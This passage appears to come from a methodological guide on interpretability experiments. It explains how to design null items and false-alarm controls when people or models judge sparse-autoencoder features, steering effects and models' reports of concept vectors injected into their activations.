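*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) applies an entirely untrained SAE to CLIP, a model that processes images and text, and compares it with trained SAEs and with random activations. The untrained SAE amounts to a collection of random directions with a rule for when each one counts as active.

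Their measures rely on human labels for photographs, such as a bird's breast pattern or the objects in a street scene. MATCHScore measures how well one to three features together pick out the images with a given label. For TAPAScore, the researchers used an image generator to change one thing in a picture, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off as they should. Both scores dropped clearly for the untrained SAE and for random activations, and TAPAScore fell to nearly zero.

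Three existing metrics did worse. The MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that strongly activate a feature are to each other, hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. This is the most worrying result for human judges, because they judge features in roughly the same way. Another failed on the bird photographs but not on the street scenes and other everyday pictures. The third rated the untrained SAE higher than the trained ones.

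The untrained SAE's MATCHScore rose with the number of features, because the best of 4,096 random features will fit a label better than the best of 128. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained score from the trained one at each size. The same problem arises whenever a researcher selects which features to show judges. If she picks the 20 highest-scoring features out of 1,000, the null items should be the 20 highest-scoring random directions out of 1,000, not 20 unselected ones.

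All these results are automated scores, and the people who supplied the labels looked at photographs, not features. Korznikov and colleagues did read some examples from their partly random SAEs, and found features for future deadlines and for words expressing kindness. But they concentrated on the highest-scoring features and don't report a rate. They also published images that activate features of trained and untrained SAEs for CLIP. They found some trained features clearer in two of the four layers, but many ambiguous in the other two. A blinded version of that comparison would have provided an estimate of f.

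### SAEs trained on untrained networks

A researcher can also randomize the network instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* with Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each model and on three randomized versions of it. The first version was the model before any training. The second had all its weights replaced with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third was similar but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token as it enters the network.

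They also built a control in which even the words carried no information. They fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so a repeated word got a different vector each time.

A language model wrote an explanation of each of 100 features per SAE. It was then given texts with highlighted tokens and used the explanation to classify which highlights marked the feature's activations. The score is the chance that it rates a correct example above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained network and the randomized versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Among the individual features shown, 16 from the trained network scored between 0.63 and 0.99, and four from the control scored between 0.46 and 0.57.

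The overlap isn't universal. The randomized versions of the smallest models scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues also point out that Bricken and colleagues (2023) could use such scores to tell trained one-layer networks from random ones. A single language model generated all of Heap and colleagues' explanations.

#### What the random networks' features respond to

Many features of the random networks respond to a single token. One feature, from a model before its first training step, responds to "trainers" in a text about tennis lessons, another about medical simulators, and an advertisement for running shoes. Another feature, from a model with fully random weights, responds to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The language model's explanation of this feature describes nouns for people or entities with authority over something, a deeper meaning than the real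 but very simple pattern supports.

The opposite error also occurs. All five examples shown for one feature of the trained network mention Procter & Gamble, but the language model described the feature as responding to fragments of words, and that explanation scored 0.71. A person would probably have noticed the company name immediately, which is one reason not to treat automated scores as estimates of human verdicts.

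Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the trained networks from the randomized ones. They calculated the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens, which is low for a feature that responds to one token and high for a feature that responds to many. Entropy increased from layer to layer in the trained models, but was generally lower and didn't rise in this way in the randomized ones. Features of the randomized networks also became harder to explain the more tokens they responded to, whereas some features of the trained network responded to many tokens and still had good explanations.

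A researcher could also ask judges a similar question, whether a feature responds to anything beyond a single word, and calculate f separately for it. A judge who doesn't count single-word features as meaningful would reject many features of a random network but might still accept random directions in a trained one. The order of null items from weakest to strongest therefore depends partly on the question.

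#### Where the structure comes from

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses, both about superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. One is that the text already has this structure when it enters the network, and that random weights largely preserve it. Suppose that an input x is a mixture of many features, few of which are strong at a time. The vector z lists their strengths, the matrix D holds their directions, and ε is noise:

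x = Dz + ε

A layer of random weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The random layer changes the features' directions to those given by WD but leaves their strengths z the same. An SAE can look for these features after the layer much as it could before. The equation leaves out the nonlinear steps of a real network, but in a small simulation the structure survived those too.

The other hypothesis is that random networks amplify such structure or even create it. The researchers passed two kinds of artificial data, superposed features and Gaussian noise, through a small random network. Before this step, SAEs needed far fewer active features to reproduce the superposed data than the noise. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, which suggests that the network's output is fairly sparse whatever the input. The researchers find some support for both hypotheses and leave open which matters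 more.

The control can't show whether the network creates structure. The language model explains features by reading the text, and in the control the text is unrelated to the activations, so the score would be close to chance even if the network created plenty of structure.

### Random networks as a general test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) proposes comparing interpretability findings in general with results from random networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon into a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

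Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a version of BERT whose weights were entirely random. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained a simple classifier to predict whether the review was positive. The classifier did better than chance. They suggest also running every analysis on the same architecture with random weights, and testing whether the trained network gives a stronger result. They report that for classifiers like this one, the test removes some false discoveries and makes the remaining effects substantially smaller.

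A simple way to run the test is to randomize the network 19 times. If randomization makes no difference to the result, the trained network has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first among the 20. The random weights should have the same mean and variance as the trained ones, because otherwise the networks may differ only in the size of their activations. In the Pythia experiments, models randomized this way resembled the trained ones more closely than models before their first training step did.

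Heap and colleagues raise the objection that an untrained network still processes its input, so an SAE may faithfully describe the simple processing it performs. The same objection applies to the film-review classifier. "Awful" and "wonderful" enter the network as different vectors, and random weights don't erase the difference, so the network's activations still carry some information about sentiment.

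The objection is correct, and it limits what these items can measure. A judge who says that a random network's feature responds to "trainers" has made no mistake. The signal is present if the question is whether the feature has a clear meaning, so counting that verdict as a false alarm would make the false-alarm rate f too high. But a random network did not learn the feature in training, so the signal is absent for the claim that it did, and f for that claim really is high.

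Beating a random network is also "a very low bar", as Méloux and colleagues put it. A feature can be clear and learned but still irrelevant to what the network does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a network does not necessarily use a feature that someone can describe well. To show that the network uses a feature, a researcher has to intervene on it, for instance by steering, which requires its own null items.

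Most rating studies are meant to show that a method finds meaningful directions, so random directions in the trained network are the natural null items. A few random input sets are worth adding to show how often the judge sees patterns that aren't there. The rates for the two kinds of item should stay separate, because their average would depend mainly on how many of each the researcher included.

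### Matching the surface

If a judge can recognize null items of any type by their appearance, the judge will reject them for the wrong reason and f will be too low. Null items should therefore match the real items in the following properties.

- Firing rate: An SAE feature is inactive on most tokens, whereas a random direction gives some value on every token. Setting all values below a cutoff to zero makes the two comparable. Chanin did this for a whole SAE with random weights, adjusting the threshold until about 25 features were active at a time, as in the trained original.
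- Token frequency: If the real items highlight ordinary words and the null items highlight rare fragments and stray symbols, judges will soon learn the difference.
- Text length: Longer excerpts contain more topics, and so more material for an accidental pattern.
- Highlighting: Null items need about as many highlighted tokens as real ones, with the same color scale and the strongest token in the same place.
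- Number of examples: Larger sets contain more accidental patterns. For a property found in one text in ten, the chance that at least three texts share it rises from the 7 percent calculated earlier for ten texts to 32 percent for twenty.

A researcher can also match null items to real features too closely. Suppose a real feature responds only to the word "small", and she searches for a random direction whose top examples also share a single word. The null item then contains the kind of pattern that judges are supposed to detect. She should match how common the highlighted tokens are, not how similar they are to each other. She can then check whether a simple classifier, given only the surface properties, can tell null items from real ones. If it can, judges may be able to as well.

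### A worked null item

Suppose the real item is a feature from a 73,728-feature SAE on Gemma-2-2B, and 160 of the SAE's features are active on an average token. An average feature then fires on 0.22 percent of tokens, or about 21,700 tokens in a corpus of 10 million. The judge sees 20 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activations highlighted.

The researcher draws 2,304 random numbers, scales the resulting vector to length one, and takes its dot product with the activations at every token. She leaves out the first token of each text, where many language models have extreme activations, and does the same for the real features. She finds the value that exactly 21,700 tokens exceed, subtracts it from all the results, and sets everything below zero to zero, so that the random direction fires as often as the real feature. She then takes the 20 strongest tokens, at most one per text, and cuts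 out 32 tokens around each, with the strongest token in the same position as in the real item.

The highlighted tokens are much rarer than the real feature's, so she draws 200 directions, calculates the typical frequency of the top tokens for each, and keeps the direction whose frequency is closest to the real feature's. She does this without reading the excerpts, because throwing out directions that looked meaningful would remove the items that judges are likely to accept.

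A judge accepts the item and writes "court cases". The researcher finds that 12 of the 20 excerpts come from court reports, which make up 1 percent of the corpus. The researcher counts this as a false alarm, and includes it in f, only when testing whether the SAE finds more meaningful directions than chance would. It is not a false alarm about whether the excerpts have something in common, because the judge has described them correctly.

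## Choosing null items for steering experiments

A null item for a steering experiment is a text produced without the vector under test, even if the vector's concept appears in the text. The judge gets the same question for every item. Suppose a researcher adds a vector for the sea to a model's activations and asks for a story about a weekend. If the story takes place on a beach, the judge can correctly say that it is about the sea, but many weekend stories take place on a beach, so the vector may have changed nothing.

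Each kind of null item tests a different explanation for a positive verdict.

| Null item | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Unsteered text | The concept would have come up anyway |
| Text steered with a random vector of the same length | Any disturbance of the model has this effect |
| Text steered toward another concept | Any strong vector with a meaning has this effect |
| Two unsteered texts, one labeled as steered | The judge names a difference whenever someone asks for one |

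Unsteered texts need to come from the same model and the same prompts as the steered ones, because a concept's natural frequency varies widely with both. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured how likely two large open models are to produce the word "apple" without steering. Qwen3-235B gives "apple" a probability of 97 percent when told to name a word, so a steering vector for apples would seem to work almost perfectly with this prompt. The probability falls to 2.4 percent when the model is told to pick a random word. Llama 3.1 405B gives "apple" a probability of only 0.01 percent when told to name a word.

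If steered text scores higher than unsteered text, that may only show that the vector disturbed the model, so a comparison with a random vector is also needed. The random vector usually has the same length as the real one, but vectors of equal length can disturb the model by different amounts. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models whether they noticed a vector in their activations. Concept vectors worked best at strengths of 2 and 4, while random vectors had no effect on the answers until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8. A careful study would therefore include one random vector of equal length and a longer one that disturbs the text as much as the real vector does.

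A vector for another concept is a harder null item because it steers the model in a meaningful direction. A vector for trumpets might make any story more vivid, and a judge looking for the sea may take the vivid description as a sign of it. The other concept should be clearly unrelated to the one the judge is looking for. A vector for sand, for example, could lead the model to write about the sea, so a judge who finds the sea in the text may be right.

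### Pairs of unsteered texts

Two unsteered texts from the same prompt differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A judge who compares a steered text with an unsteered one will therefore see some differences that steering didn't cause. Suppose the judge can name any change and looks for ten properties, such as humor or mentions of food, each of which independently appears in 30 percent of texts. The chance that at least one of them appears in the text labeled "steered" but not in the other is about 90 percent.

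The rate is much lower, but not zero, if the judge has to say whether one particular property has increased. If the judge has to pick the text with more of that property, the right baseline is 50 percent, as long as the researcher randomizes which text carries the label.

Null pairs, which consist of two unsteered texts, require some randomness in the model's writing. Many researchers set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next word. The two unsteered texts are then identical, and the judge will see at once that nothing changed. The researcher therefore has to raise the temperature for both the null pairs and the real ones. Otherwise, only the null pairs would contain random differences.

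### Damaged fluency

Strong steering damages text. In Lindsey's experiments, a dust vector at high strength made the model claim to see a speck of dust, and higher strengths often produced garbled text. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) found that 55 percent of Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent at the highest strength reported. A judge who has seen a few broken texts will recognize steering by the repetition alone, so f will be too low if all the null items are fluent.

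One remedy is to reduce the steering strength. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts each vector at a high strength and lowers it until the model stops repeating itself. This removes the most obvious sign of steering, although the text may still be stilted or wander off topic.

The researcher can also damage the null items to the same degree as the steered texts. If the real vector makes 12 of 100 texts repetitive, she lengthens the random vector until it also makes 12 of 100 repetitive. She should measure damage by repetition or broken grammar, not by the text's probability under the unsteered model, because a story that turns to the sea for no reason is improbable even if every sentence is flawless.

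Leaving out incoherent texts is the simplest solution, but it changes what the rates mean. Suppose that 40 of 100 steered texts are incoherent and the judge accepts 30 of the other 60. Lederman and Mahowald calculate rates from coherent answers only, which would give 50 percent. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, instructed their judge to count incoherent answers as negative, which would give 30 percent. Lederman and Mahowald also kept steering strengths at which, for some layers, as few as 5 percent of the answers were coherent. Those few may be mostly the answers that the vector affected least. Researchers should report how many texts were incoherent, separately for real and null items, whichever method they use.

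### Reading the scores of a steering study

Fang and colleagues steered two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, aiming to trigger one of five strategies, such as planning the next steps or backtracking from a mistake. A judge compared each steered continuation with an unsteered one from the same starting point and decided whether the steered text showed the strategy more explicitly. In the final test, three language models judged each pair by majority vote. On competition mathematics, steering with SAE features succeeded in 76 percent of cases on average, compared with 62 percent for vectors made by contrasting examples.

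The comparison with unsteered text accounts for how often a strategy appears naturally. Interpreting the 76 percent also requires knowing how often the same judges see more planning in one of two unsteered texts. As with Kissane and colleagues' raters, the lowest score the judges gave any method is an upper limit on f, provided f is the same for every method's texts.

The limit varies widely between strategies. For backtracking in Qwen3-8B, the lowest score on the mathematics problems was 0.12, from a method that inserts written instructions into the reasoning. SAE steering scored 0.78, so most of its successes must be real. For planning in the same model, the lowest score was 0.61 and SAE steering scored 0.92. The true f for planning may be close to zero, but it could also be above 0.5, perhaps because nearly any stretch of mathematical reasoning contains something that resembles a plan.

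The human annotators agreed with the model judges at a rate of 0.82, but people and models may both see plans where there are none. Pairs of unsteered texts would give an estimate of f for each strategy. The five strategies could also serve as null items for each other, for example by having the judges say whether text steered toward planning shows more backtracking.

### Asking a model about its own activations

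Researchers can also use the steered model as the judge. They tell it that they may inject a "thought" into its activations, add a concept vector on some trials, and ask whether it detects an injected thought. These experiments routinely include trials without an injection. Researchers know the right answer on every trial, so they can measure both h and f directly.

This judge assesses whether the model detected the injection, which is different from whether the steering shows in the text. When Lindsey injected a vector for the ocean, the model denied any injected thought in one answer and continued, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." A reader would probably call this successful steering, but Lindsey counts it as a failure to detect the injection.

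He made a vector for each of 50 random words by recording a model's activations on "Tell me about [word]" and subtracting the average for other words. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. Anthropic's released versions of Claude gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 3.6 percent.

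#### Conditions for a rate of zero

The low false-alarm rate depends on the model's training and the question. Some unreleased versions of Claude, trained to avoid refusals, often reported injected thoughts when there were none. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes 20 percent of the time without an injection. With an injection, the rate rose to 42 percent, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

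Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in two open models, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. Three versions of the prompt produced no false alarms in either model, including one that falsely described injections as rare and asked for caution. False alarms increased when the prompt didn't mention injections or described them as "on the tip of your tongue".

The base version of Gemma3-27B, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, reported an injection in about 40 percent of trials that had one. Without null trials, this would look better than Opus 4.1's 20 percent. But the base model also reported an injection in 42.3 percent of trials without one, so its answers could not be used to tell whether an injection had occurred.

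Macar and colleagues also removed the direction in activation space that makes the assistant version of Gemma refuse requests. Detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. They conclude that refusal training hides an ability the model already has. But the figures also fit a change in criterion alone. If the true false-alarm rate was originally 0.1 percent, which would usually be measured as zero, d′ was about 1.85 before the change and 1.81 after it.

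A vector trained to improve detection had a larger effect, raising the detection rate by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, still without false alarms. At a d′ of 1.85, a hit rate of 75 percent would come with a false alarm rate of about 12 percent, so a looser criterion alone could hardly explain the result.

#### A push toward yes

To test whether a steering vector makes the model more likely to say yes to any question, researchers keep the injection and ask a question whose answer is obviously no. Lindsey did this with Opus 4.1 and found no increase in yes answers. Trials without an injection can't test for this bias because the vector is absent. Injecting a vector for a different concept doesn't work either when the model is asked whether an injection took place, because the correct answer is still yes.

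Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, got the opposite result with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. They injected a vector into one sentence, asked the model whether it had detected a thought there, and compared the logits of "YES" and "NO" (the scores the model gives possible next words before converting them into probabilities). Without an injection, the logit for "NO" was 3.96 higher. The strongest injection at the first layer shifted the difference toward "YES" by 3.19, and after adjustment for the model's original preference for "NO", it appeared to detect injections with 97.3 percent accuracy.

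But the same injection moved the balance by 3.22 on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. The apparent detection was therefore entirely a push toward answering yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) seems to report the same test, so it isn't independent confirmation.

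#### Why the two results can both be right

The studies measured different things. After a shift of 3.19, "NO" was still ahead by 0.77 on average. If "YES" and "NO" are the only possible answers, the probability of "YES" rose from about 2 to about 32 percent. A researcher who looked only at the most probable answer would mostly have seen "NO" before and after the shift.

A push toward yes is even harder to see in the answers to factual questions. If "no" leads by 10 logits, a shift of 3 raises the probability of "yes" from 0.005 to 0.09 percent. If "no" leads by only 3, the same shift raises it from about 5 to 50 percent. So the unchanged answers in Lindsey's experiment don't prove that the vectors didn't push the model toward yes. Without an injection, a good control question should have about the same probability of a yes as the question about injected thoughts.

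The effect also depends on the layer of injection. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Hahami and colleagues found the strong push only when they injected vectors near the beginning of the network. At layer 20, close to the relative depth that worked best for Opus 4.1, the vectors pushed answers slightly toward no for both kinds of question, and detection was at chance.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly why the control question matters. The researchers steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, and removed the vector before asking the model about the injection. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might notice such a change, the probability of a yes was 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent with one. Answers to the control questions, which were factual and had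 clear answers, shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The factual questions are weaker evidence than they seem. A rise from 0.8 to 39.9 percent is a shift of about 4.4 logits, which would raise an answer that starts at 0.001 percent to only 0.08 percent. A general shift of that size could therefore easily go unnoticed. The researchers also asked questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Those answers shifted by up to 25.8 points, and with some prompts they shifted more than the answers about injection did.

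Lederman and Mahowald used control questions similar in form to the real one. Without an injection, neither of their models gave false alarms, in 30 trials for Qwen3-235B and 50 for Llama 3.1 405B, and steering rarely changed the models' answers to plain factual questions. Lederman and Mahowald then told Qwen that on half of the trials a researcher would give it the feeling of having hands. At one layer and strength, the steered model said yes 29 percent of the time. It also said yes in 16.3 percent of coherent answers when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. At the settings the paper focuses on, the detection rate for real injections was higher than both of these rates, so these false alarms don't account for all of the detections.

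| Study | Model | What the researchers measured | Yes without an injection | Effect of an injection on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Written answers | 0 of 100 | No increase in yes |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Logits | About 2% (calculated) | Same shift as for the real question |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Probability of yes | 0.8% | Under 0.2 points if factual, up to 25.8 if confusing |
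| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Written answers | 0 of 30 | Mostly under 3% yes if factual, 16 to 29% in two questions phrased like the real one |

In another control, Lederman and Mahowald asked the steered model whether a different model had received an injection. At many layers it answered yes about as often as when asked about itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. At some layers it answered yes much less often about the other model, and in an earlier version of the paper they took this as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. But the question about the other model came in a much longer prompt. When they put the question about the model itself in a similarly long prompt, the rate of yes answers to that question was low too, and they dropped the interpretation. A control prompt should therefore match the real one in length as well as form.

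#### Choosing instead of answering yes or no

A bias toward answering yes can't help a model locate an injection. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B ten sentences, injected a vector into one of them, and asked for its number. They moved the injection through all ten positions so that a preference for a particular number couldn't raise the score. At the best of 77 combinations of layer and strength, the model was right 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. With 500 or more answers for each combination, luck alone would produce a best score of only about 13 percent.

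The model could also identify which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83 percent accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the injection was made in later layers. So the model does carry usable information about the injection, at least for early layers, even though the detection test showed only a push toward answering yes.

#### Random vectors as hits or false alarms

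Researchers disagree about whether a model is wrong to report a random vector as an injected thought. Lindsey injected long random vectors, and the model reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials. He thinks these reports may be genuine, since something had entered the activations. Rivera and Africa count such reports as errors. They trained seven models to detect concept vectors, with random vectors in an eighth of the training trials. One of their models, Gemma 2 9B, rejected 94 percent of the random vectors, and these rejections would be misses under Lindsey's interpretation.

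Rivera and Africa's models learned to recognize particular directions rather than disturbances in general. Gemma detected 64 to 96 percent of concept vectors made by other methods when their cosine similarity to the training vectors was about 0.7 or more, but at most 9 percent when it was below 0.3. A random vector is almost at right angles to the training vectors, so it is easy to reject.

In the main test, all seven models had a false-alarm rate of zero on trials without a vector. In a separate test of where in the prompt to inject the vector, Gemma's rate was 4 to 6 percent. A version trained with injections a quarter of the way through the network reported an injection on every trial, including those without a vector.

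Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report almost no shift toward yes for random vectors of the same length as their concept vectors, so length alone doesn't produce a yes. Concept vectors could still make the model more likely to answer yes to questions in general, which only the control questions can test.

#### Naming the concept

A model that correctly reports an injection may still guess what the concept was. In Lederman and Mahowald's study, Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 percent of those answers were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald told their grader, another language model, to accept anything closely related to the injected word. The 821 words included "fruit", "banana", "cherry" and "lemon", so a guess of "apple" could count as correct for all four.

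Naming therefore needs its own false-alarm rate. A researcher can estimate it by pairing each answer with the concept from a different trial and giving the mismatched pairs to the same grader, which doesn't require running the model again. If the grader accepts 3 percent of them, a correct naming rate of 10 percent is well above guessing, but a rate of 4 percent probably isn't.

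## Running the session: mixing, blinding and numbers

A null item yields a usable false-alarm rate only if the judge treats it like any other item. Null and real items therefore belong in one session, with one format and one set of instructions. For yes-or-no verdicts on features, the researcher can work in this order:

1. Render every item with the same template, so that font, color scale, layout and number of excerpts give nothing away.
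2. Replace feature numbers, layer names and file names with random codes.
3. Shuffle the items separately for each judge, in blocks that each contain the same share of null items.
4. Offer "no pattern" as an answer.
5. Give no feedback after practice.
6. Write down, before the first verdict, which judges and answers to exclude.
7. Keep the key, meaning the list of null items, from everyone who talks to the judges until all verdicts and exclusions are final.

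Judges tire, and their standards drift over a long session. If every block has the same share of null items, the drift affects null and real items about equally. Each judge gets a separate order because a null item may look especially poor right after a very clear feature, and with a single order, all the judges would see it there.

### The answer form, feedback and the key

A judge who has to describe every item will find something to describe, so the form needs a "no pattern" answer. That answer should take as much work as describing a pattern. If judges have to write a description to answer yes but only click to answer no, they will drift toward no as they tire, which lowers both h and f. The researcher can ask for a sentence with either answer. For a no, the judge could describe the most plausible pattern they considered and rejected.

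Feedback would spoil a yes/no session. The researcher knows the right answer only for the null items, so telling judges when they were wrong would teach them what null items look like.

Every trial in a two-choice task has a right answer, so researchers can give feedback if they want people to do as well as possible. Borowski and colleagues gave it after each trial, and participants without a background in neural networks said it helped them learn new strategies. But learning can also raise baseline accuracy. When the researchers repeated six trials from each condition at the end of their first experiment, accuracy rose most in the condition without reference images (images that illustrate what a unit responds to), and many participants said they remembered the trials. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and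 colleagues gave feedback only during practice.

The person who explains the task should not know which items are null, because they can accidentally give hints in conversation. In the study by Borowski and colleagues, the first author instructed each participant in person. This probably did little harm, because a computer displayed the images and the participants didn't know the aim of the study. The risk is greater in a small research group whose members discuss features as they rate them. Researchers often act as their own judges, and they can still do so if a script draws the null items, stores the key, and shows nobody the items before the session.

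Blinding can also fail by accident. In the blinded comparison of two SAE types described earlier, a software problem led the raters to judge one model's attention features separately, so they knew which part of the network those features came from. They still didn't know the SAE type, so the main comparison remained valid. A comparison between parts of the network would be weaker, because a rater who expected attention features to be confusing could have judged that batch more strictly. Each batch needs its own null items, because an f from one batch may not apply to another that the same raters judged on a different day with different expectations.

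### Testing for leaks

After the session, the researcher can tell the judges that some items were null and ask them to guess which. A high score doesn't prove a leak, because judges will naturally name the items they rejected. Given the 100 features, 40 of which carry a signal, and 50 null items, the judge from the first section (h = 0.90, f = 0.30) rejects 46 features and 35 null items. If he guesses that everything he rejected was null, he names 70 percent of the null items and only 46 percent of the features, although nothing has leaked.

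The rejected items provide a better test. Only 4 of the 46 rejected features carry a signal, so they should look to him much like the 35 rejected null items. Suppose he guesses that 25 of the 35 null items (71 percent) were null, but only 17 of the 46 features (37 percent). That difference is too large to attribute to chance. He has probably noticed something about the null items other than the missing signal, and the researcher should ask him what it was. They may have contained more numbers, or their excerpts may have begun in the middle of a word more often.

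The other leak test uses the surface classifier mentioned earlier instead of judges. This could be a logistic regression trained on text length, the number of highlighted tokens, how common those tokens are, and the share of punctuation. The researcher tests it on items left out of its training data. A convenient score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random null item as more null-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is chance performance.

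With 50 null items and 100 features, chance alone can produce scores between about 0.40 and 0.60, which would hide a moderate leak. A script can generate far more items than anyone will judge, and with 1,000 of each kind the range narrows to about 0.47 to 0.53. The researcher can run this test before the session, find which property distinguishes the null items, and correct it.

The classifier must not see the items' words. Real items often share a topic, and a classifier that reads the text would use that topic to separate them from null items, as judges are supposed to do. Even without the words, the classifier can find differences that no person would notice, such as an average of 31.6 tokens instead of 32. To see whether a leak affected the verdicts, the experimenter can compare f, the rate at which judges accept null items, between the null items that the classifier found most typical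 of real ones and the rest. If judges accepted 35 percent of the most typical null items and 10 percent of the others, 35 percent is closer to the true rate.

### The share of null items

In visual search tasks, such as screening luggage X-rays for weapons, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Adding null items to a session makes signals rarer, so it can also change judges' verdicts on the real items.

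Signal detection theory predicts how far the criterion should move. Let π be the share of all items in the session that carry a signal. A judge who wants to make as few errors as possible should place the criterion at

c = ln[(1 − π)/π] / d′

The table applies this to a judge with the running example's d′ of 1.81 and a dictionary in which 40 percent of features carry a signal.

| Null items in the session | Items with a signal (π) | h | f |
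|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 75% | 10% | 0.38 | 0.02 |

Without null items, this judge would accept about 38 of the 100 features. In a session that is half null items, the same judge would accept about 25 of them. Real judges don't know π and probably adjust less, but the direction should be the same. The rate of positive verdicts and f therefore have to come from the same session, so a researcher can't correct verdicts from an old session without null items using an f from a new session that has them.

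The shift is a reason to use few null items, but using too few makes the results imprecise. Suppose a judge has time for 100 verdicts, and the researcher wants to estimate the difference between the positive rate p and f, which are 0.54 and 0.30 in the running example. The 95 percent margin of error on the difference is about 19 percentage points with 50 null items, 21 with 25, and 30 with 10. Reducing the share of null items from a half to a quarter therefore loses very little precision, but reducing it to a tenth loses a lot. A share between a quarter and a third seems a sensible default.

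Some eye tests use a higher share of catch trials. In *Response time and response time variability as indicators of response quality*, Ungewiss, Mallot and Schiefer (2021) raised the share to 25 percent for false positives and another 25 percent for false negatives so they could closely monitor the quality of people's answers.

#### What to tell the judges

Judges also form expectations from the instructions. If they are told only that they will see "features found by our method", they may assume that nearly all the features mean something. If they are told that a quarter of the items are null, they may keep count and accept the last items because they think they have already rejected enough. Knowing the exact share of null items doesn't help an honest judge much, since nobody knows how many of the real items carry a signal.

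A true but vague statement avoids both problems. It tells judges that some items have no pattern, that the share is not fixed, and that "no pattern" is a normal answer. Every judge should get the same wording, because differences may affect the false-alarm rate. In Macar and colleagues' experiments with steered models, small changes in how the prompt described injections moved that rate from zero to well above zero. To test how sensitive her own judges are to the wording, a researcher can give half of them a different statement and compare f between the halves.

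### Mixing or a separate control group

A researcher can give the control condition to a separate group of people instead of mixing null items in with real ones. Zimmermann and colleagues did this with an image-recognition network. In each trial, participants saw two copies of an image, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy they thought would activate one unit of the network more. Four groups of 50 online workers also saw nine reference images for the unit, with a different kind for each group. A fifth group of 50, the control, saw no reference images.

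The group without reference images was right in 60 percent of trials. The group shown computer-generated images designed to activate the unit as strongly as possible was right in 67 percent (68 in the paper's summary), and the other three groups were right in 66 to 67 percent. Going by the reported errors, the computer-generated images added about 7 points, give or take 5. Compared with the chance level of 50 percent, the gain would have looked like 17 points.

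People could beat chance without references because the images contain clues. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object uncovered is correct 63 percent of the time, and so is always choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer area.

A separate group can't learn from the other conditions, and the researchers could add new conditions later without repeating the old ones. But the groups can differ in more than the reference images. The group without references earned $0.70 instead of $1.95, had lower minimum times, and did not have to get a practice block fully right. It also needed different attention checks, because the usual ones relied on reference images.

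These differences affect who remains in the data. Someone who guesses on every trial has a 50 percent chance of getting the required two of three attention checks right. In the groups with references, a guesser also had to get four of four practice trials right within five attempts. The chance of that is about 28 percent, so only about 14 percent of guessers would pass both requirements. The baseline group may therefore have kept more guessers. But even if one person in ten had guessed throughout, the baseline would fall by only about one point, which would hardly affect the result.

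The group without references also measures something different from a null item, because people who see no reference images can't imagine a pattern in them. A group that saw nine images from the wrong unit might have scored below 60 percent, because a false theme could have led some people away from the clues in the image.

For yes-or-no verdicts, mixing null items with real features works better than giving the null items to a separate group. Judges who see only null items have nothing to compare them with, so they may lower their standards until something passes, or realize that nothing has a pattern and reject everything. In either case, their acceptance rate would not apply to judges who see mostly real features. With mixing, each judge applies much the same criterion to both kinds of item, and differences between judges cancel out when the two kinds are compared.

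### Line-ups and Rorschach sessions

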